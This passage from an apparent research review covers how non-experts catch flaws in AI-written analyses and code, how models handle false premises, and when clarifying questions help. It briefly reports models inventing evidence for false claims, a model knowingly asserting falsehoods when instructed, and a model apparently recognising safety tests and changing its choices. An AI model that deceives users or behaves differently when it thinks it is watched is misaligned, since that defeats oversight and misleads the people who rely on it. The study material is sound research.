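| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Used a bar chart of correlations to present the results to managers | 8 |
| Set an arbitrary cut-off for correlations and treated them as causes | 5 |
| Drew a chart whose scale made tiny differences look large | 3 |
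| Described a data-cleaning step that the code did not perform | 0 |
| Failed to report that the analysis had found no relationship | 0 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.7 of the eight flaws. They noticed the first five, which could be found in the text, about half the time. They noticed the last three only 5% of the time, because finding those meant comparing the text or chart with the code or numbers behind it. For example, the correlations were about −0.005, or practically no relationship, but the write-up explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant without reporting this result.

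These results complicate the idea that omissions are especially hard to spot. The analysis measured adoption in only one way and ignored seniority, and 12 of the 20 people noticed each omission. One likely reason is that the researchers had given participants a list of relevant columns, including seniority and two other measures of use, which they could compare with the analysis. Virk and Liu's participants had no such list of what affects television sales. The two groups also differed in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

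Participants also noticed flaws more often in the plan (39%) than in the finished notebook (28%), counting only the five flaws that appeared in both. The gap was largest for the removal of people who did not use the tool, which 12 participants noticed in the plan and only five in the notebook. Plans may be easier to question because they contain fewer details and no results. But the gap could also exist because participants saw the plan first and may not have bothered to repeat themselves, or because they edited the plan directly but wrote a separate critique of the notebook.

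### Programmers checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* is a more controlled test of whether people catch silent flaws, though in code rather than data analysis. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each asked an agent to write six short programs for jobs such as merging class timetables or working out what a customer owed. Two programs had a silent flaw, two had an obvious one and two were correct.

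The researchers gave participants automatic checks and warned them that these covered only basic functions. Correct programs and programs with silent flaws passed the checks. Programs with obvious flaws failed, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could question the agent, edit the code and test it on their own examples.

They repaired 28 of 71 silent flaws (39%). They recognised four more but failed to repair them, so the catch rate as defined here was about 45%. The share they repaired varied widely between tasks, as the table shows, but confidence hardly changed.

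| Task | Silent flaw | Repaired | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Used the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
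| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Work out what each customer owes | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants had to get a program past the checks before moving on, so they could hardly ignore an obvious flaw. The paper reports that people readily identified such flaws, but it gives no separate catch rate for them and no false alarm rate for the correct programs. The comparison therefore shows how much a warning helps, but not how well people tell sound code from flawed code without a warning.

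In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the automatic checks. In 23 cases, they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether the code was right. In 40 cases, they tested something relevant to the task, and in 35 of those the test could have exposed the flaw. In five of the 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but did not recognise what it meant.

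The program in the refund task ignored refunds, so it would still show a total of $50 for a customer who paid $50 and got it all back. Rerunning an example without a refund could not reveal this. A useful test needed a charge and a full refund for the same customer, and the participant had to know that the total should be zero.

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent flaw remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had repaired the flaw, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they had not. Participants who repaired the flaw also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself.

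Participants repaired 28% of silent flaws in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but more of their checks led them to recognise the flaw. They also repaired 12 of 24 silent flaws when the previous program had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the visible failure and the silent flaw. This fits the idea that people relax after things go well, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six participants.

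### How much expertise helps

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more programming skill repaired more of the silent flaws. The six beginners repaired 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use of these tools did not seem to teach people how to check the output.

These groups are small. The beginners had only 12 silent flaws between them, so catching one more would have raised their rate by eight percentage points. Results also varied more between tasks than between skill levels. Knowing which kinds of flaw are likely might therefore help a workflow designer more than knowing how skilled the reviewer is.

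Ma and colleagues' results suggest that some flaws take expertise to catch, since the only people who recognised the circular model were two data scientists. The evidence is thin, though. Even if a quarter of all non-experts could spot such a flaw, there would be about an 8% chance that a random group of nine included none of them. The time limit may also have kept some people from noticing a problem they would have found the next day.

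The evidence that expertise is not enough is stronger, because a few failures by experts can establish it. In Ma and colleagues' study, four of the six experts who trained a model submitted a circular one. The advanced programmers left more than 40% of silent flaws in place, although they knew how to read every line.

Both studies had people rate their own expertise. If those ratings contained a lot of random error, the true link between expertise and success at catching flaws could be stronger than it appears. Even so, a workflow should not treat an expert's approval as proof that an analysis is sound.

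### Why less skilled workers sometimes gain the most

Results were more encouraging in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reported a 34% increase in problems resolved per hour among novice and low-skilled workers.

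AI can also narrow the performance gap between more and less educated people. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution, and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI assistant. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it.

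The participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI earlier did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations. They had evidently learned something rather than just copied an answer, so using AI does not have to leave people as uninformed as the two designers in the staff-turnover study.

Both sets of findings can be true because a catch rate covers only cases where the AI is wrong, while a productivity study averages over all cases. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a user catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors without making any correct answers wrong. The user's accuracy with AI is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. The invented figures below apply this formula to a non-expert who catches nothing and an expert who catches half the errors.

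| | Non-expert (*c* = 0) | Expert (*c* = 0.5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| With an AI that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| With an AI that is right 30% of the time | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

The non-expert gains 40 points with the better AI without catching any errors, but both people would have done better alone than with the worse AI. A non-expert who accepts everything the AI says gains whenever it is right more often than they are, so a large productivity gain is weak evidence that they can catch flaws.

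*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants did different kinds of task, and some had help from the 2023 version of GPT-4. Everyone improved on product-development tasks that suited the AI. Cruces and colleagues report these gains as about 43% for consultants who had started in the lower half and 17% for those in the upper half.

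The researchers designed another task so that the AI would get it wrong unless the consultant guided it closely. Consultants had to choose the brand with the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with AI alone and 60% of those with AI and training in how to use it. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training clearly did not solve the problem.

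The task in effect contained the false premise that the spreadsheet held everything that mattered. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have been more likely to approve a wrong one written with AI. Current models may well solve this problem, but users will still meet others where they cannot tell in advance whether the AI will be right.

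*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In the studies where AI narrowed gaps between weaker and stronger users, it supplied expertise that the weaker users lacked or worked on tasks where its output was reliably good. The customer-support assistant, for example, had learned from successful agents' conversations. In the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide which of its output to accept. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) similarly reports that less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

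How quickly people discover a mistake probably matters too. A support agent who passes on a bad suggestion may hear within minutes that it did not work, while a business owner who follows bad advice may wait months for the results, and many other things will have affected profits by then. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which entrepreneurs in Kenya received business advice from AI. On average, the advice had no significant effect on revenue or profits, but owners who had been doing well gained and those doing badly lost.

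Who benefits from AI may depend on how much time they have. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) followed 36 students on a graduate course in data analysis. On short tasks of about 15 minutes, students with more technical experience did better without AI, but the study detected no such advantage when students used it. On homework done over a longer period, those with more technical experience earned higher grades even though everyone had the same AI. The group was too small for the first result to prove that the gap had closed. Still, it makes sense that AI would help most when students would otherwise not finish, and that knowledge would matter more when they have time to improve on the AI's first attempt.

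Catching flaws may take more than subject knowledge. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. AI raised average performance, but people gained little or even did worse if they lacked skill at getting useful answers from the AI, filtering them and verifying them. That skill predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject reduced the spread in results. Anand and Idan take this as a sign that standard workflows can make up for some differences in skill, although a smaller spread could also mean that the strongest users did less well.

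## Having the AI check the premise before it answers

People miss many of the flaws in finished work, so it would help to find a flawed premise before the AI writes anything. AI models sometimes do this without being told to check. If someone asks why the diabetes drug metformin is banned in the United States, a good assistant replies that it isn't. A workflow can also make the check a separate step. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false premises models already catch and how much the added check harms their answers to ordinary questions.

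### How common false presuppositions are

The CREPE researchers found a false presupposition in about a quarter of their Reddit questions, but the share is lower in other sources. For *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for the 200 drugs that American doctors prescribe most often, then clicked on a random suggestion in the "People also ask" box up to ten times in a row. Of the 4,012 questions they collected, 16.1% had a false presupposition. The metformin question is one of their examples. Another 7.5% implied something dangerous, such as taking a dog's medicine.

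False presuppositions also clustered. A suggested question contained one 23% of the time when the previous question did, and 15% of the time otherwise. Google's suggestions combine many people's searches, so this does not show any one person's thinking going wrong. But someone who follows up on a mistaken idea will probably be shown related mistaken ideas.

Conversations with chatbots may contain fewer false presuppositions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found them in about 13 of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%.

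All these figures come from general or medical questions, and results could differ for requests to analyse the user's own data. The figures also exclude assumptions the AI adds, which Wu found in every programming task.

### What models do unprompted

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models dispute false claims without being told to look for them. They put about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge to the models, wording each in five ways that differed in how strongly they presupposed the claim. The table shows the five strengths, with invented wording from the shop example.

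| Strength | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Did the July emails raise sales? |
| Mild | I think the July emails raised sales. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | What evidence shows that the July emails raised sales? |
| Writing request | Write a report on how the July emails raised sales. |
| Writing demand | Write a report proving that the July emails raised sales, and cite authoritative sources. |

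Sathyanathan and colleagues ran most models with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For GPT-5 Mini, they compared minimal with medium reasoning. The next table averages the results over all five strengths.

| Model | False claims disputed, reasoning off → on | True claims confirmed, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 64% → 75% |
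| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% → 66% | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% → 68% | 74% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 87% → 86% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to dispute 26% to 42% of the false claims. Those averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. When the user demanded a report with evidence, the models failed to dispute 37% to 70% of them. Replies that took no side counted as failures too.

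Qwen 3 8B improved partly by disagreeing more often in general. With reasoning on, the share of false claims it disputed rose by 12 percentage points, but the share of true claims it confirmed fell by 7 points.

The researchers also read 240 replies in which two of the models, with reasoning turned on, had supported a false claim. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. Usually it then introduced a small factual error while gathering support for the claim, and built the rest of its argument on that error. About 12% of the replies contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for a report. A user who sees only the finished report may not know that the model had expressed doubt.

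An AI model graded the replies, though its grades agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of about 400. AI also wrote most of the questions. But every claim appeared at all five strengths of user belief, so the study gives good evidence that wording affects whether a model agrees. The shop owner could therefore improve the chance of catching a false premise by asking "Did the campaign raise sales?" before asking for a report on how much it did. The drawback of neutral wording is that the models also agreed less often with true claims when the user expressed less belief in them.

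### Results for newer models

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models that were available in December 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Some figures for later models come from Anthropic's spring 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the developer's tests of the new model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores cannot be compared with those in its earlier cards.

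Later models are not necessarily better at everything related to this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate heading for false premises in its section on honesty, but it reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when its instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. Both behaviours involve going along with something doubtful that the model has been told, though neither is the same as missing a false premise.

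Xiong and colleagues report higher scores on their medication questions. GPT-5 correctly handled 91% of the false presuppositions, GPT-4o 86% and Haiku 4.5 84%, while most of the open models they tested handled about half or fewer. GPT-5's score is probably inflated, because GPT-5 also helped select the questions and graded the answers. The test kept only questions that GPT-5 and a smaller version of it both labelled as faulty. The researchers checked samples of GPT-5's labels and grades against human judgement, but a false presupposition that GPT-5 could not recognise was still unlikely to get into the test.

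### Why spotting nonsense is easier

Another set of scores comes from BullshitBench, a public test of whether models object to meaningless questions. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* gives the example of asking how much of the change in a company's quarterly earnings came from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. The second version has 100 such questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, three AI models from different companies judge whether each reply clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it or accepts it.

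Scores vary widely between models. In May 2026, petergpt, who maintains *BullshitBench v2*, added results for the chat version of GPT-5.5. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Claude models did much better, and AI Productivity reported that they held nine of the top ten places.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the benchmark confuses noticing that a question is nonsense with bluntly refusing to answer it. A model that says fonts do not affect earnings, then suggests some real causes to investigate, has noticed the problem, but the judges might call its reply only a partial challenge. Across the 8,000 replies analysed, how often a model agreed with any of the top scorers correlated with its own score at above 0.95. The critique presents this as evidence that the benchmark rewards a single style of reply, but the evidence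 is weak because the top scorers reject nearly everything, so agreeing with them is almost the same as scoring well.

The basic objection still holds, and a low score does not prove that a model failed to notice the flawed premise. But the style of the reply matters a great deal to non-experts, who cannot judge the analysis themselves and may not recognise a tactful hint in the third paragraph as a warning that the whole question was mistaken.

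Even if a model rejected 95% of these questions, nobody should expect it to catch 95% of flawed premises in real analyses. A model can tell from the wording alone that fonts do not drive earnings. But "July would have matched June" is a sensible sentence that happens to be false for this shop, and a model has to check last year's figures to find that out. People have the same difficulty. In the Moses illusion, they notice the error when a question puts Nixon on the Ark, but often miss it when the question puts Moses there instead of Noah.

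*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured how much harder the plausible cases are. Its measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A program that looked only at which words a question contained scored 0.87 on a benchmark where the unanswerable questions are often philosophical, but 0.59 on CREPE, where ordinary people wrote both the faulty and the sound questions on the same forum. A more sophisticated method that used a model's internal activity fell from at least 0.97 to about 0.7.

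A model may also recognise a strange question as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a blog post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's findings from one set of safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for the older Mythos 5.1. The post points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. These were not tests of false premises, but a model that suspects a trick question might look harder for the trick than it would in everyday use.

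### A premise check, step by step

Wang and colleagues describe a common way to check premises. A model extracts the presuppositions from a question, checks each one, usually against documents, and then writes an answer that accounts for the results. An analysis often has too many premises to check them all, so the version below also ranks them.

1. **List the premises.** Turn the question into a statement, such as "The July campaign raised sales by some amount", and write down what has to be true for it to hold. Then sketch the planned calculation and add everything that it takes for granted.
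2. **Rank them.** For each premise, work out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion, and consider whether an error of that size is believable.
3. **Test the most important ones.** Use the user's own data first and outside sources second. Record whether the evidence supports the premise, contradicts it or does not settle the matter.
4. **Correct, ask or proceed**, as in the table below.

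| What the evidence says about the premise | If the conclusion depends heavily on it | If it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | Proceed | Proceed |
| Contradicts it | Correct it before answering, and explain why | Correct it in passing |
| Does not settle it | Ask the user, or give an answer for each possibility | Proceed, and state the premise |

The sketch of the calculation in the first step is essential because the AI introduced the June comparison itself, and a check of the owner's question alone could miss it.

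Recording the results of the premise check before the AI drafts its answer also helps. If the same reply contains both the check and the analysis, a model may list "sales would otherwise have stayed flat" as an assumption and then proceed with the analysis unchanged. A builder can prevent this by running the check as a separate request and starting the analysis only after every important premise has a result.

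### Checking the July campaign

The shop's report estimated a gain of $1,000. The table lists five of the report's premises and, for each, the value at which the campaign would break even if the other four were correct.

| Premise | Value in the report | Break-even value | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July orders without the emails | 1,000 | 1,100 | Contradicted: last year's rise suggests 1,280 |
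| July orders with the emails | 1,300 | 1,200 | Supported by the shop's own records |
| Profit per order | $10 | $6.67 | Unsettled: the emails may have offered a discount |
| Full cost of the campaign | $2,000 | $3,000 | Unsettled: the owner's time may not be included |
| Orders that customers would otherwise have placed in August | 0 | 100 | Unsettled: there are no August figures yet |

The number of orders that July would have brought without the emails is a bigger worry than the actual July order count, because nobody recorded it and an estimate could easily be off by 100 orders. The gain is most sensitive to the actual count, where an error of less than 8% would wipe it out, but a shop is unlikely to miscount its own sales by 100 orders.

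Last year's figures contradict the June premise, so the AI should correct it before asking about anything else. With only 20 extra orders, each would have to earn $100 in profit for the campaign to break even. A discount or a few hours of the owner's time can only make the result worse, so the AI no longer needs to ask about them. Correcting the most important premise first can save the user from answering several questions.

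The assistant could now reply that the table does not show that the campaign paid for itself, and that last year's pattern suggests it lost about $1,800. It should add that this estimate relies on a single earlier summer, and ask whether anything unusual happened then. The replacement premise also needs testing, but 1,280 is so far above the break-even value that it could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

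The later steps work only if the AI lists the June premise. One possible safeguard is to give the AI a few fixed questions to ask for each common type of analysis. For a claim about causes, it could ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. For a prediction, it could ask where the model's record of past outcomes came from, which would have exposed the made-up label in the staff-turnover study. The AI could still miss a flawed premise, but it would not have to suspect a problem before looking for one.

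### Weak checkers reject true premises

Checking the premise can make replies to sound questions worse, which tests made up mostly of faulty questions do not reveal. Wang and colleagues compared simply answering the question with several methods for catching false presuppositions, using four sets of questions and models from several families. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the reply clearly identified the false presupposition in a faulty question, or did not try to correct anything in a sound one.

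The methods that did best on faulty questions tended to do worst on sound ones. Simply answering did best on sound questions, although it rarely challenged a false presupposition. The researchers then estimated how each method would perform in normal use, where about 13% of questions are faulty:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on faulty questions) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

By this measure, the best method was simply to answer the question. The worst was to ask the model whether the question contained a false presupposition and use its verdict to write the answer.

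To find out what went wrong, Wang and colleagues gave the models correct lists of presuppositions and asked whether each was true or false. The table shows some results for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested.

| Question set | How Gemini 3 Flash checked | False premises rejected | True premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about cancer | From memory | 93% | 67% |
| | From memory, with reasoning | 98% | 78% |
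| | With web search | 96% | 69% |
| Questions built from Wikidata facts | From memory | 92% | 26% |
| | With web search | 94% | 24% |

The checker in the first row did very well at catching false premises, but it also rejected two-thirds of the true ones. A test containing only false premises would have missed this. Reasoning made the checker reject more premises of both kinds, and web search barely helped. The smaller models did worse still, and most rejected more than half of the true premises in both sets.

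Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they cannot prove. For example, a checker that found no record of whether a competitor was open last July might declare that the competitor was closed. The third step of the procedure therefore needs an "unsettled" result. The checker in this experiment had to choose between true and false. A third option might reduce such errors, though a checker could also overuse it and pass every difficult premise back to the user.

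The overall score is a harsh standard for any premise check because sound questions are much more common than faulty ones. A method that loses one point on sound questions has to gain 6.7 points on faulty ones to compensate, and the scale allows a gain of at most four. Any method that loses more than about 0.6 points on sound questions therefore lowers the overall score, however well it handles faulty ones.

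But the formula treats a needless correction and a missed false premise as equally bad. The shop owner would probably accept several unnecessary warnings to avoid losing another $1,800, whereas someone asking trivia questions would not. The 13% figure may also be too low for subjects such as medicine and law, where the researchers expect ordinary users to make more mistakes. The results are evidence against checking every premise every time, but they don't rule out checking premises when a decision depends on them, particularly if the AI can test them against real data.

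### Why the model's confidence is little help

One way to run fewer checks is to check only when the model seems unsure of its answer. Wagner's results suggest that this would miss most false premises. He tested five small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 500 without. He measured a model's confidence by how much probability it gave to the words of its own answer. Using confidence to detect false presuppositions scored between 0.49 and 0.58, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

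A model's confidence in an answer mostly reflects how well the answer fits the question. A model can assign high confidence to 300 as the result of 1,300 minus 1,000 even if subtracting was the wrong thing to do. In a separate test, Wagner found that confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the question was answerable. A confidence score can therefore be useful without detecting a false premise.

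Asking the models directly whether a question's premises were sound worked slightly better. Four of them scored 0.64 to 0.67, but the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

Wagner then told two of the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Each model received 120 faulty questions and 120 sound ones. He compared giving this instruction with every question to giving it with only 35% of them, chosen either at random or by a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise faulty questions from the model's internal activity.

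| When the model received the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: faulty / sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: faulty / sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Always | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| For a random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| For the 35% that the probe picked | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

The instruction made the models object far more often, but hardly improved their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones. Llama challenged more than half of the sound questions, in one case claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than faulty ones. Someone who adds "check my assumptions" to every request could get much the same result from a weak model, and a non-expert would have trouble telling the good objections from the bad.

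With the probe, Llama challenged three faulty questions for every sound one, compared with 1.3 when it always received the instruction, but it caught fewer of the faulty questions. Few non-experts could use a probe, because it needs access to a model's internal activity, which the usual chat services don't provide.

Even when a model challenges the right question, its explanation may be wrong. When the models always received the instruction, an automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of faulty questions with Llama and 61% with Qwen. Wagner notes that the comparison missed some valid corrections that were worded differently.

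Larger models may well be better at telling false premises from true ones. On the Wikidata questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false premises and 26% of the true ones, separating them much more clearly than either of Wagner's models did. But it was far less discriminating on cancer questions, so builders have to test a premise check on the kind of work it will be used for.

### When a source supports the false premise

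Testing a premise against outside sources works only if the AI weighs those sources sensibly. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong. For every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right without it.

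In most of the models, a wrong answer from a "verified source" had more influence than the same answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. The models tended to follow the note more often when it sounded more authoritative. Developers have trained models to resist agreeing with users, but Kumar and Chopra's experiments suggest this training may not make them more sceptical of documents.

In the shop example, the assistant might find an email company's "verified" claim online that summer campaigns raise orders by 30%. That matches the false result exactly, so a careless check would count it as support. The shop's own figures for last July are better evidence. A workflow can make this mistake less likely by testing premises against the user's data before searching the web, and by having the AI record who published each source and whether they had something to sell. Kumar and Chopra tested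 trivia questions that the models could already answer correctly. A model with no information about a particular shop has even less to weigh against a confidently worded source.

### What the check cannot reach

A check at the start cannot cover choices that the AI has yet to make. Even when the original request is sound, an agent may decide halfway through a job to drop incomplete rows, or to leave out people who never used a product. The notebook that Ma and colleagues gave their participants left out such people, so it could not be used to compare users with non-users. To catch such assumptions, the workflow has to repeat the check whenever the plan changes, or keep a record of these choices for someone to examine afterwards. If the same model repeats the check, it may miss a problem that it missed when it made the assumption, but a different model might catch it.

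Other premises depend on facts that no dataset or website contains. Perhaps only the owner knows that a competitor closed for repairs last July, or that a large customer placed an unusual order in June. Organisations have many facts like these, such as whether a sales team counts an order when the customer signs or when the money arrives. An AI can work out that its conclusion depends on one of them, but it can't find the answer by searching, so it has to ask someone or guess.

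## Asking the user clarifying questions

Suppose the owner uploads only this year's sales, so the assistant cannot check last July's. It can assume that July would have matched June, or ask whether July is usually busier. The question takes the owner a minute to answer and might prevent a second failed campaign, but only if the owner knows the answer.

### What a question is worth

A rough calculation shows when a question beats a guess:

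value of asking = (chance that the assumption is wrong) × (chance that the user can settle it) × (loss avoided) − (cost of asking)

In an invented example, the June assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the owner has an 80% chance of knowing what July is normally like. If the assumption is wrong, the owner will run a second campaign that loses $1,800. Answering costs the owner $20 in time and irritation. Asking the question is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $1,800 − $20 = $412.

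Now suppose the owner bought the shop in the spring and has only a 10% chance of knowing the answer. The value of asking falls to 0.3 × 0.1 × $1,800 − $20 = $34. Asking is still marginally worthwhile, but it reduces the expected loss from the June assumption only from $540 to $486. The central weakness of clarifying questions for non-experts is that users who know less have a greater need for the AI to get its assumptions right but are less able to help it do so.

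The question is worth even $34 only if an owner who doesn't know the answer says so. If the June assumption is right, the campaign made $1,000, and an owner who wrongly guesses that summers are busy will cancel a profitable repeat. If that happens 10% of the time when the assumption is right, it costs 0.7 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $70 on average, which lowers the question's value from $34 to −$36. A clarifying question should always allow "I don't know" as an answer.

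*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this calculation. The AI compares the expected result of its best action now with the expected result if it could first hear the user's answer, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the cost. In the first shop example, repeating the campaign without asking gains 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $1,800 = $160 on average. An owner who can settle the matter repeats the campaign only if it pays, which is worth 0.7 × $1,000 = $700 on average. With an 80% chance of a useful answer, asking gives an average of 0.8 × $700 + 0.2 × $160 = $592. That is $432 more than acting without asking, and subtracting the $20 cost gives $412 again.

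Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a set level, which ignores how serious a mistake would be. But the guessing games and the diagnosis task started from a known list of possible answers, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases. An assistant analysing the shop's sales has no complete list of the assumptions it might have made, and it cannot calculate the value of a question it has not generated.

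*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test of whether agents ask about the right things. The test leaves some facts out of a planning problem, and a program calculates how much worse the plan could be without each one. It also leaves out facts that make no difference to the plan, since a good agent shouldn't ask about those.

### Questions a non-expert can answer

Whether the user can settle an issue depends heavily on how the assistant words the question. "Should I adjust for seasonality?" requires the shop owner to choose a statistical method. The owner probably knows whether sales usually rise in July, so the assistant can ask that instead and then choose the method itself. The table gives more examples.

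| Question about method | Question about a fact | What the answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Should I adjust for seasonality? | Do sales usually rise in July? | Which figure to compare July with |
| Should I exclude outliers? | Did any customer place an unusually large order in June or July? | Whether one order distorts the comparison |
| Which profit margin should I use? | Did the emails offer a discount, and how big was it? | The profit on each extra order |
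| What should the model predict? | Do you have a list of people who left, with dates? | Whether the staff-turnover model is possible at all |

To rewrite a question, the AI can work out what would make one method better than another, then ask about that in the user's terms. It can also suggest where to find the answer. For example, an owner who doesn't remember last July's figure may have it in an old tax return.

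*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examines what makes clarifying questions answerable in software repair. The researchers removed details from 500 real bug reports and had models ask for what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to request something the user could see, copy or do, such as "Which Python version?" or "Share the stack trace" (the record a program prints when it crashes). Unanswerable ones asked about the software's inner workings or called for expert judgement, such as "What is the optimal version?"

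The researchers then trained a small model to ask answerable questions about the details that mattered most. They tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with an AI standing in for the user.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed by the coding agent | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

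The trained model beat GPT-5 by only three bugs, so its main advantage was asking fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and a smaller version of GPT-5 with the same share had a 29.6% success rate.

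Even the best questioners asked for something in the original report less than 40% of the time. Real users may know either more or less than they write in a bug report.

Another approach is to let experts choose the questions and use AI only to word them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes a chatbot that follows medical flowcharts. One AI agent picks the flowchart, another interprets the patient's replies, and a third puts the clinical questions into plainer language. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, the chatbot picked the right flowchart about 84% of the time and followed its steps with over 99% accuracy. Its weak point was therefore identifying the type of problem. Because the patients were simulated, the results don't show whether real patients would understand the questions.

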